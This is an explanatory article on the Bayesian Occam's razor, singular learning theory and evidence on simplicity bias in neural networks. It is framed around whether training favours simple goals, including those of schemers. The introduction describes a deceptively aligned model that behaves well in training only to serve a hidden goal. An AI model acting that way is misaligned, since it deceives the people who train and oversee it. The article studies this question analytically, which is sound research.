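# The Bayesian Occam's razor and whether training favours simple goals

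## Computing the Occam factor for two competing hypotheses

The Bayesian Occam's razor is the tendency of probability theory to favour the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the same data equally well, without any added rule in favour of simplicity. A hypothesis flexible enough to fit almost any data has to spread its probability over all the outcomes it allows, so it gives less to the one that occurred. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys laid the foundation for this kind of comparison in 1939, and the physicist David MacKay brought it to neural network researchers in the early 1990s.

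The idea has since entered arguments about AI safety. Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its error on training examples. Many different networks can reach the same low error. If a trained model has something like a goal, many goals may fit the training data too, including the one the developers intended, a slightly different one, or an unrelated one that leads the model to behave well in training only because doing so serves that goal. AI safety researchers call such a model a schemer, or deceptively aligned. Inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one model rather than another that fits equally well. Some writers think a preference for simplicity makes up enough of that bias to decide which goal a model gets, and some add that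 schemers have the simpler goals. Judging such a claim requires knowing how large the penalty on complexity is and what it depends on, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow in cases that don't involve neural networks.

### Best fit times Occam factor

Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, compete to explain data D. Each has a prior, its probability before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

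P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The second ratio compares marginal likelihoods, which MacKay calls the evidence. Most hypotheses have adjustable parameters, w, and the likelihood P(D | w, H) is the probability of the data once those parameters have definite values. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all the values, weighting each by a second prior, the one over parameters:

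P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

The razor comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior. A parameter setting that fits the data very well raises the marginal likelihood only in proportion to its prior probability.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, a paper of 1992, turned the integral into a product that anyone can compute. The integrand usually has one sharp peak, at the most probable setting w*, and the area under a peak is roughly its height times its width. The height is P(D | w*, H) × P(w* | H). Write Δw for the width, which is the uncertainty that remains about w after the data. Then

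P(D | H) ≈ P(D | w*, H) × [P(w* | H) × Δw]

The first term is the best-fit likelihood. The term in square brackets is the Occam factor, a name MacKay credits to the physicist Stephen Gull. If the prior is flat over a range of width W, its density is 1/W and the Occam factor is Δw/W, the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible.

If a parameter could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and the data narrow it to a range about 1 wide, the Occam factor is about 1/100. A rival hypothesis that fixed the parameter in advance has no such penalty, so the adjustable hypothesis must, at its best fit, make the data a hundred times more probable for the data to support both equally. MacKay suggests thinking of the adjustable hypothesis as a hundred separate sub-hypotheses, only one of which remains consistent with the data. The penalty is heavy for a parameter that needs fine tuning and almost nil for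 one that fits over most of its range.

With several parameters the width becomes a volume. If the peak has the shape of a multidimensional bell curve, the Occam factor is

P(w* | H) × det(A/2π)^(−1/2)

where A, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior at w*. It records how sharply the peak curves in each direction, and a sharper peak has a smaller volume.

From here it is a short step to the rule that charges for parameters by number. Each independent data point adds roughly the same curvature, so with n data points A is about n times some average matrix B. For d parameters, det(nB) equals n^d × det(B), and the exponent −1/2 turns n^d into n^(−d/2). Take logarithms, drop every term that does not grow with n, and what remains is

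log P(D | H) ≈ log P(D | w*, H) − (d/2) log n

Statisticians know this as the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Its penalty reflects the uncertainty about each parameter, which shrinks as 1/√n, so with 10,000 data points each parameter multiplies the marginal likelihood by roughly 1/100. But the advantage of a better fit grows faster than the penalty. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), which uses the same split to analyse how transformers choose between simpler and more complex patterns in a prompt, cites earlier results that when the more complex pattern is the true one, its lead in log likelihood grows linearly with the data. Because the log penalty grows only logarithmically, it can delay the acceptance of a true but complex hypothesis but not prevent it.

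The formula also omits the prior over parameters. In neural networks, d/2 overstates the complexity because many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

### Forty million to one

MacKay's best-known illustration, which his textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) repeats, is a diagram with all possible data sets along a horizontal line. Each hypothesis spreads a total probability of 1 along the line. A simple hypothesis allows few data sets and gives each a high probability, while a flexible one allows more and gives each a lower probability. The simple hypothesis is therefore better supported if the observed data fall where both have some probability, and the flexible one is better supported if the data fall outside the simple one's range.

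The chapter then works through an example with the data −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number is the previous one plus a whole-number constant. The other is that each number x is followed by cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. With c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, the cubic rule reproduces the sequence exactly, then continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. Nobody believes the cubic rule, although it fits the data as well as "add 4" does.

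For the first hypothesis MacKay lets the starting number and the constant each take any whole value from −50 to 50, which is 101 values. Only one pair gives the data:

1/101 × 1/101 ≈ 0.00010

For the cubic, each fraction has a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Some fractions can take more than one form (−1/11 is also −2/22, −3/33 and −4/44), so c and d each have four chances of coming out right and e has two:

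1/101 × (4/101 × 1/50) × (4/101 × 1/50) × (2/101 × 1/50) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹²

If both hypotheses have equal prior probability, the odds are about forty million to one in favour of "add a constant". Each hypothesis fits the data perfectly at its best setting, so the entire ratio comes from the Occam factors.

The odds against the cubic depend a fair amount on MacKay's choice of ranges. If he had fixed all three denominators at 11 beforehand, the odds would drop to 101², or about ten thousand to one. He concedes that the figure depends on subjective assumptions but holds that the direction of the effect does not. He is right for this pair, because the cubic has more to specify under any even-handed choice of ranges, but the same may not hold for every hypothesis with more parameters.

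Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, show why by computing MacKay's diagram for a case small enough to enumerate. Their data are nine points on a grid, each with one of two labels, which makes 512 possible data sets. Three of their models draw a boundary across the grid using one, two or three adjustable weights. A fourth has no parameters and gives every labelling the same probability, 1/512. The fourth is the simplest by parameter count, yet it spreads its probability the most widely. It gives tidy labellings a lower probability than the other models do, and a large range of messy ones a higher probability. They conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning". They also found that their models did not all share a single order of data sets from simple to complex. The razor therefore penalises a model for spreading its probability over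 many data sets, and the number of parameters is only a rough sign of how widely it does so.

### A simplicity prior is a separate penalty

Everything so far concerns the ratio of marginal likelihoods. Someone who thinks simple hypotheses are more likely to begin with can also express that belief in the ratio of the priors. MacKay's 1992 paper calls this "a second sort of Occam's razor" and leaves it out of the calculations. The two razors are easy to confuse, and they can favour different hypotheses.

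Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, an article from an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, includes a dialogue in which Galileo and Aristotle time a ball dropped from the tower of Pisa, using a watch that shows whole seconds. Aristotle predicts only that the ball will take anything from 0 to 5 seconds to fall, and so puts a probability of 0.2 on each reading. Galileo has an equation and puts 0.9 on a reading of 3. The watch shows 3, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1 in Galileo's favour, which is 2.17 bits (the logarithm to base 2).

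Aristotle is still not persuaded. He says that a theory with precise constants and squared times is one of hundreds of equally complicated theories somebody could have proposed, so it should start with a lower probability. He sets the penalty at 20 bits, about a million to one, and estimates that nine more such observations would offset it. His arithmetic is right, since ten observations at 2.17 bits each give 21.7 bits.

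The Arbital dialogue doesn't use the terms "Occam factor" or "marginal likelihood". It uses "the quantitative form of Occam's Razor" for the 20-bit penalty, which MacKay sets aside. The 4.5 to 1 ratio corresponds to MacKay's razor, and here it favours the theory with the longer formula because that theory makes the narrower prediction. Anyone arguing that training "favours simplicity" therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

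The automatic penalty is also not enough on its own to rule out every bad hypothesis. MacKay discusses the physicist E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which says that the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be. It has no free parameters and gives the data a probability of 1, so no rival can have a higher marginal likelihood. Its low prior probability rules it out, because a similar hypothesis could have been written down for every possible data set, and they all have to share a limited amount of prior probability.

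The most developed way to derive a figure like 20 bits is the theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. As Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes it, a hypothesis is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next observation, and its complexity is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Each additional bit halves the prior, so a 16-bit program starts at 1/65,536. The ideal predictor runs every possible program, weights each by this prior and by how well it has predicted so far, and adds up their forecasts. No real computer could do this, but the theory serves as a standard of what an ideal reasoner would conclude.

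The standing objection is that program length depends on the programming language. A rule that takes 200 bits in one language could take a single bit in another whose designer gave it a dedicated symbol. Arbital's reply considers a perverse language that encodes the rule "the next digit is 1 with probability 99%" in one bit but needs 200 bits for a sensible rule that learns the frequency from experience. On data that are half ones and half zeros, the 99% rule loses about two bits per digit relative to the sensible rule, which overtakes it after roughly a hundred digits. To protect a bad hypothesis for longer, the designer would need a language so contrived that the trick would be obvious.

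Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, finds no principled way to single out the most natural description language. The choice matters because description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every hypothesis, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. He also draws on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter under which choosing a language for Solomonoff's predictor is exactly equivalent to choosing a prior over computable hypotheses, so the subjective assumption remains, hidden in the choice of language. Solomonoff himself came to accept this view late in life.

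The objection is more serious for competing goals than for falling balls. Arbital's reply works because the two rules keep giving the data different probabilities. Two goals that lead to identical behaviour on every training example give the training data the same probability, so each further example of the same kind adds zero bits of evidence for one over the other. No number of such examples can offset a 20-bit penalty, so any advantage one goal got from the choice of language remains.

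### Where the calculation misleads

The formula's weak point is its sensitivity to the width of the prior. The Occam factor contains P(w* | H), the prior density at the best setting, which falls as the prior gets wider. Widening each parameter's flat prior tenfold divides the marginal likelihood by ten for each parameter, even if no setting in the added range fits the data well.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, show how the width of a prior affects the marginal likelihood, using a bell curve with an unknown centre. Once the prior over the centre is moderately wide, the data almost entirely determine the estimate of the centre. Widening the prior further lowers the marginal likelihood but leaves the predictions for new data unchanged. In their example, a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place and a visibly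 poor fit has a higher marginal likelihood than a model with a vague prior and good predictions. A prior spread evenly over an infinite range makes the marginal likelihood meaningless, which is why MacKay insists on priors that add up to 1 when comparing models.

A second experiment tests generalisation, which is how well a model predicts data it has not seen. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. They compared a model that allowed all nine frequencies with one that allowed only three. The nine-frequency model can represent the true curve and recovered it much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model, which was too simple. These are natural logarithms, so the gap corresponds to odds of more than ten billion to one in favour of the three-frequency model.

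This happens because the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each data point given the points before it, an identity that *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* also gives. Early predictions, made from almost no data, count as much as late ones. The flexible model predicted badly at first and better from about the fiftieth point on, but its poor start kept its total behind until nearly the three-hundredth. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the same nine-frequency model a prior under which the higher frequencies were likely to be weak, as they in fact were, it did well at every stage. The poor start therefore came from a carelessly chosen prior over the parameters, but a reader who saw only the two totals would have blamed the extra frequencies.

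They propose dropping the early terms and scoring a model only on the later points. Dropping the first 84 terms reverses the ranking, 28.9 to 11.45 in favour of the nine-frequency model. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, questions how well this remedy works in deep learning.

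Lotfi and colleagues also ranked 25 image-recognition networks. With a tight prior over the parameters, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As they loosened the prior, the correlation turned negative, although the accuracies barely changed. This result deserves more caution than the others, because nobody can compute the integral for a network of that size. They instead estimated it by multiplying the height of a single peak by its width, and their own one-parameter example shows how this can fail. When a wider prior takes in more equally good peaks, the true marginal likelihood stays level while the estimate falls. The main alternative is the ELBO, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, but *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (2026) reports that choosing model settings by that bound does not always produce an Occam effect.

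These objections don't persuade defenders of the method to give it up, and Lotfi and colleagues partly defend it themselves. In their view, the marginal likelihood correctly measures how probable a hypothesis, including its prior, made the data. General relativity made a sharp prediction about Mercury's orbit, while its rivals could have accommodated many orbits, so the comparison rightly favours relativity. They object only to using the marginal likelihood to forecast which model will predict best after training.

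MacKay faced a different complaint from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who disliked talk of Occam factors because he saw it as an excuse for small models. Gelman cited the statistician Radford Neal's view that deliberately limiting a model's complexity does not help when the problem is plainly complex. MacKay agreed that one should build models as large as one believes in, and that favouring simple ones for arbitrary reasons is a mistake. He claimed only that inference done properly produces the razor anyway. His example was a curve with infinitely many parameters and one further quantity that controls how wiggly it is. The wiggliest curves fit the data best, but the calculation favours an intermediate value of that quantity. *Sparsity by Default* (2026) shows the same peak at an intermediate value in Gaussian process regression, a standard curve-fitting method whose settings researchers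 still choose this way. Gelman accepted the example but still objected to calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that some coefficient is exactly zero. He preferred to keep every term and shrink its coefficient.

On that account the razor is a by-product of inference, and it cannot justify assuming in advance that the simple answer is true. It also still depends on the prior. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* removes one kind of arbitrariness by measuring simplicity as message length, which does not change when the parameters are expressed in other units, but the message length still depends on the prior. MacKay's 1992 paper treats the prior as part of the hypothesis, so the same equation with two different priors counts as two hypotheses, and we can use the data to compare them.

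That answer suits a scientist who is free to propose priors and test them. But with a trained network, the prior describes a physical process, and an analyst's prior is wrong if it doesn't match how often training from random starting parameters would produce each kind of model. Some researchers have tried to estimate the Occam factor from the training process itself. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes work by Smith and Le, who used the width of the low-error region where SGD converged as their estimate of Δw.

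## Measuring complexity in neural networks, where counting parameters fails

MacKay's formula calculates the width of a peak from its curvature, but in a neural network the curvature is zero in many directions. If a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, its output depends on the weights only through the product ab, so doubling a and halving b changes nothing. The best-fitting settings therefore form a curve along which the likelihood is constant. This makes the determinant in the Occam factor zero, and under a flat prior the formula gives the peak an infinite width. Larger networks have many more directions like this. For instance, when a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

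A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the error curves upwards in every direction around the best one. A model that fails either condition is singular, as neural networks are. In the mildest cases, the formula can be repaired by counting only the parameters that have an effect. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that Smith and Le's estimate from the width of the low-error region went little further than this. In harder cases, the flat directions cross, or the error rises as the fourth power of distance instead of the square, and no count of parameters gives the right answer. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe solved the general problem with tools from algebraic geometry, and his solution is the core of singular learning theory.

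### Volume in place of width

Watanabe's method starts from the volume of parameter space in which the network does almost as well as it can. Let L(w) be the average loss per example at setting w, meaning minus the log of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a law of the form

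V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry. The multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. If m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so each halving means it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough setting.

Two examples show that λ can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Each has two parameters, which range from −1 to 1. In the first, the excess error is w₁² + w₂², so the settings with excess error of at most ε fill a disc of area πε. The area shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1, which is d/2 for d = 2 parameters.

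Now let the excess error be w₁²w₂², which is the error of the tiny network above when the right output is always zero. The settings with excess error below ε are those where |w₁w₂| < √ε, and they form a cross with arms along both axes. Its area is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 5.6%. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 and the cross by a factor of about 7.

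λ can never exceed d/2. Near a minimum, a smooth error function rises no faster than some multiple of the squared distance, so the low-error region always contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. In d dimensions that ball has a volume proportional to ε^(d/2). The region may be larger than the ball but not smaller, so its volume cannot shrink any faster.

When the error is a product of even powers, λ is easy to calculate. Each power 2k gives a candidate 1/(2k), λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of candidates that tie for smallest. An error of w₁²w₂⁴ therefore has λ = 1/4. Most errors don't have this form. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates will bring them into it, with some extra factors in the calculation, but finding the coordinates is usually very hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular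 Models* (2026) lists the families for which mathematicians have calculated λ, which include mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and networks with a single hidden layer, but no transformers. It also gives a procedure for calculating λ for any polynomial in two variables.

The step from volume to marginal likelihood is short. The marginal likelihood averages exp(−nL(w)) over the prior, where n is the number of training examples. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contributes little, because over n examples its likelihood falls behind by a large factor. What remains is roughly the best-fit likelihood, exp(−nL), times the volume V(1/n), which takes the place of the Occam factor. Substitute 1/n for ε in the volume law, take the negative logarithm, and the result is Watanabe's formula for the free energy F:

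F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

L is now the loss at the best setting, and the formula leaves out terms that stop growing with n. With λ = d/2 and m = 1, it is the Bayesian information criterion.

The Occam factor's sensitivity to the width of the prior matters less here. Lau and colleagues note that λ does not depend on the prior as long as the prior gives the best setting some probability. Widening a flat prior adds the same constant to F for every region of one network, so the constant cancels when we compare two regions, but not when we compare two different architectures.

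### How more data can switch the preferred solution

In a regular model every solution has the same λ, so the formula can only compare one model with another. In a singular model, two solutions in the same network can have different values of λ. A solution that fits the data slightly worse can then have a higher Bayesian posterior, which is its probability given the data, if its λ is lower.

Suppose a network can reach two solutions. A simpler one has λ = 10 but makes an extra error of 0.001 per example. An exact one has no extra error and λ = 50. Setting m to 1 and dropping the loss they share, the free energies (lower is better) are:

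| Training examples n | Simpler: 0.001n + 10 log n | Exact: 50 log n | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 461 | simpler |
| 100,000 | 215 | 576 | simpler |
| 527,000 | 659 | 659 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,138 | 691 | exact |

The switch is abrupt because these figures are logarithms of probabilities. At 517,000 examples the posterior favours the simpler solution by about ten thousand to one, and at 537,000 it favours the exact one by about the same odds. Testing the model's behaviour at 500,000 examples would have shown no sign of the coming change.

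The exact crossing point is less reliable than the pattern, because the formula omits constants. A constant of 100 in favour of the simpler solution would delay the switch by more than 100,000 examples.

Statisticians call such a switch a phase transition. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite an experiment by Chen and others on a toy network, in which the loss fell as λ rose. The pattern appeared both in Bayesian updating as the amount of data grew and in SGD training as the number of steps grew. Theory explains the Bayesian result, but the SGD result has so far only been observed.

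When two fixed rules fit equally well, more data never change the odds between them. The formula implies that the odds between two equally well-fitting regions of parameter space do change, because more data tighten the tolerance and the region with the larger λ loses volume faster. If one solution has λ = 10 and the other λ = 11, the odds for the first grow in proportion to n, so doubling the data doubles them. As data accumulate, one goal could therefore become increasingly probable relative to another, even if both produce identical behaviour in training.

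### Estimating λ near a trained network

For a trained network, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is the λ of the region around the solution w* that training found. Lau and colleagues devised the standard method. It draws random settings near w*, giving each a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The first term favours low loss, and β controls how strongly. The second ties the draws to w*, and γ sets how tightly. If the volume within ε grows as ε^λ, the draws have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ:

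λ̂ = nβ × [average loss of the draws − loss at w*]

A solution gets a low estimate if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. The method draws its samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, as in ordinary training, but also pulls the parameters back towards w* and adds random noise.

Estimates of λ can be checked at scale in one setting, deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing non-linear between them. The network with weights a and b is the smallest example. Miki Aoyagi worked out the exact λ for these networks in 2024, and Lau and colleagues obtained estimates close to those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also trained an image-recognition network, ResNet18, with different settings of SGD. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum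 were each associated with a lower λ̂ and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero and so was the same across runs.

For language models nobody knows the true λ, so researchers look for another quantity that should vary with it. Urdshals and colleagues chose compressibility. If a solution occupies a large volume, rounding its parameters to a coarse grid should raise the loss only slightly, and they argue that the bits needed per parameter should rise in proportion to λ. They tested this on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. For each checkpoint they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the fineness of that grid increased linearly with λ̂, with R² of at least 0.98.

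That figure is less impressive than it looks, because in most of the models both λ̂ and the fineness of the grid rise smoothly through training, and anything else that rose steadily would correlate with λ̂ too. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting the grid's fineness against the training step gives similar curves. Other kinds of compression agreed less closely with λ̂. When they replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, compressibility mostly moved with λ̂ but levelled off late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the curves were too ragged to compare.

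The absolute values are a larger problem. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. Taken literally, a λ of 500 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model would mean that it could be stored in less than a millionth of a bit per parameter. Urdshals and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only within one model, with the sampler's settings held fixed.

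*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing nβ. A large value reduces bias by keeping the draws near the solution, but the sampler then moves so little that the estimate is noisy. A small value may let the sampler move into a neighbouring solution. Urdshals and colleagues found the theoretically recommended setting, β = 1/log n, unstable on language models.

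There is also no theorem showing that the sampler converges. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed it. They instead tested five samplers against known values of λ. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and when badly tuned it failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return a believable but wrong number on a small language model. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions and was accurate at others, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. Because the sampler may be biased by a different amount at each solution, comparing two estimates may not show which solution has the lower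 λ.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets, and measured the complexity of each of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. A tether to the trained weights strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the estimate.

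Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the draws to a region where the network's predictions stay intact. There the estimate came almost entirely from ordinary curvature. It equalled half of MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters, a count of the directions in which the data constrain the network more than the prior does. Corrections beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the total at the strictest setting they sampled. An estimate of a true λ should level off as the sampling becomes stricter, but the curvature count kept climbing. Their evidence covers only single components of one model on one artificial task. It still suggests that published estimates for language models measure sensitivity to disturbance at some chosen scale, which is useful but is not the exponent in Watanabe's formula.

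### Objections to λ as a measure of simplicity

Even an exact λ wouldn't settle which solutions training favours, because Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian posterior and developers train with SGD. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that theory establishes the role of λ in inductive bias only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD. Their ResNet18 result is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that SGD reaches solutions as often as the posterior predicts.

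λ also depends on the data. Suppose the tiny network uses the same weight w in both layers, so that it multiplies its input by w². If the right multiplier is 1, the error near the solution grows as the square of the distance and λ = 1/2. If the right multiplier is 0, the error is w⁴ and λ = 1/4. So λ measures how much precision a network needs to do well on one distribution of inputs, and a value for internet text need not hold for conversations with users. Lau and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a measure that ignored the data could not explain why the same architecture learns some things more readily than others.

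This property complicates predictions about goals, though, because developers shape a model's conduct mostly after pretraining. Urdshals and colleagues concede that their framework, which treats training examples as independent draws, does not yet explain what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

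The objection that bears most on arguments about simple goals is that a low λ is not the same as a short program. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, denies that the theory explains why neural networks generalise at all. To say that a network favours low-λ solutions is close to saying that it favours whatever it is built to favour. Lau and colleagues agree on that point, and illustrate it with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

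f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as one that returns its input, and f₂ a huge table of random values. Near w = 0, the output differs from the table by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. Near w = 1, the output differs from f₁ by an amount proportional to the distance from w = 1, so λ = 1/2. When both functions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the random table, although no short program could produce it.

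A low λ corresponds to a short description in one specific sense. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a code in which describing a solution precisely enough for n examples takes a length of about λ log n. This code gives the shortest descriptions to the solutions that fill the most parameter space. The architecture therefore acts as the description language, and the old problem that simplicity depends on the choice of language remains, because description length now depends on which functions the architecture makes easy to express.

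λ and program length can also diverge in computation that is more realistic than the one-parameter model. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies programs whose symbols a machine may misread with some small probability, which turns a discrete list of programs into a smooth space with a λ at each point. If one misreading of a symbol spoils the output, a misreading probability of p makes the output wrong with a probability proportional to p. The squared error is then proportional to p², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the squared error is proportional to p⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4. If these contributions simply add up, a program of 15 symbols that each tolerate one misreading has λ = 3.75, and a program of 10 symbols that tolerate none has λ = 5. The posterior therefore favours the longer program because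 it is more robust to misreading.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function. So a goal that is simpler to state than another may not have the lower λ, because λ depends on how the network implements each goal and how much damage the implementation can withstand. Lau and colleagues hope that λ matches simplicity more closely in practice. They suggest that the parameters of a real network work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so λ might track a notion of complexity that doesn't depend on the architecture. They propose this as a research direction and don't prove it.

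## Testing whether training favours simple functions and simple goals

In small networks, researchers can count how often SGD reaches each solution and check whether those frequencies roughly match the Bayesian posterior. They have much better evidence about functions, such as those that label images, than about anything resembling a goal.

### Simple functions before any training

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran the classic experiment in 2019, in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. Their network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew ten billion random parameter settings and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions turned up many times, whereas almost certainly none would have turned up twice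 if every function were equally likely.

To measure complexity, they wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and checked how far a standard compression algorithm could shorten it. The frequent functions had highly compressible strings, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

The redundancy that makes networks singular helps to explain this, because a function that needs only a few units leaves the other parameters free to vary. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024, showing that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter space. However, Mingard and colleagues showed in 2025 that setting up a network in a more chaotic regime weakens this bias towards simple functions and harms generalisation.

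### Does SGD choose as random sampling would?

Drawing random parameters until a setting fits every training example gives a sample from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution the parameters are drawn from. If SGD found each function as often as this sampling does, the Occam factor would describe both training and inference.

In the 2020 paper *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD comes close to sampling functions according to their Bayesian probabilities. They trained networks many times from different random starts and counted how often SGD arrived at each way of labelling a set of test images. The counts closely tracked the estimated Bayesian probabilities, but those estimates relied on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide.

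Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested finite networks. The volume hypothesis is that settings that generalise well take up most of the volume of settings that fit the training data, so SGD is more likely to land on one. Earlier tests had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until they found ones that fitted up to 32 training examples. These generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and a sampling method from molecular dynamics, and found that in many cases the typical network with low training loss generalised about as well as SGD's, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference.

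They needed to know how many of the settings that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. Random guessing would almost never find such settings, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It moves through parameter space by changing a few weights at a time, and it penalises moves into any combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Eventually it visits all combinations equally, and the size of the penalty each one needed shows how many settings it contains. To make the settings countable, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1.

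Results for their smallest network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were as follows (test accuracy in per cent):

| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent on the whole set | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

Across three networks and two data sets, gradient training's lead over random sampling was always smaller with 600 training examples than with 30. But in four of the twelve comparisons the lead grew between 300 and 600, and at 600 it still ranged from 5 to 14 points. The randomness of SGD doesn't seem to cause this lead, because gradient descent on the whole training set beat SGD in 16 of 18 cases.

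So the volume of parameter space accounts for much of what training finds, and gradient descent adds some bias. How much it adds on large data sets is still uncertain, because the calculation took up to 645 hours for a network of about 150,000 weights. Test accuracy is also a coarse way to compare methods, since two methods can both score 80% and make different mistakes. This matters for predictions about goals, which depend on exactly which function training picks.

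### More data can help or hurt the intended feature

A preference for simplicity doesn't settle which solution wins, because fit counts too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as an attempt to compress the training labels. A solution's cost is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N examples:

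total cost = description length + N × (bits lost per example)

As with the free energy, a short, inaccurate rule is favoured when N is small but not when N is large. The complexity penalty here is fixed, though, whereas the free energy's penalty grows as log n.

In one experiment, networks had to say whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digits were coloured, and in one set-up the colour matched the correct answer in 75% of images. A rule based on colour has a loss of 0.81 bits per example, while a perfect digit-reading rule has a loss of zero. If the digit rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the networks should switch to it after about 1,230 examples. The networks did switch from colour to digit shape as the number of training examples grew.

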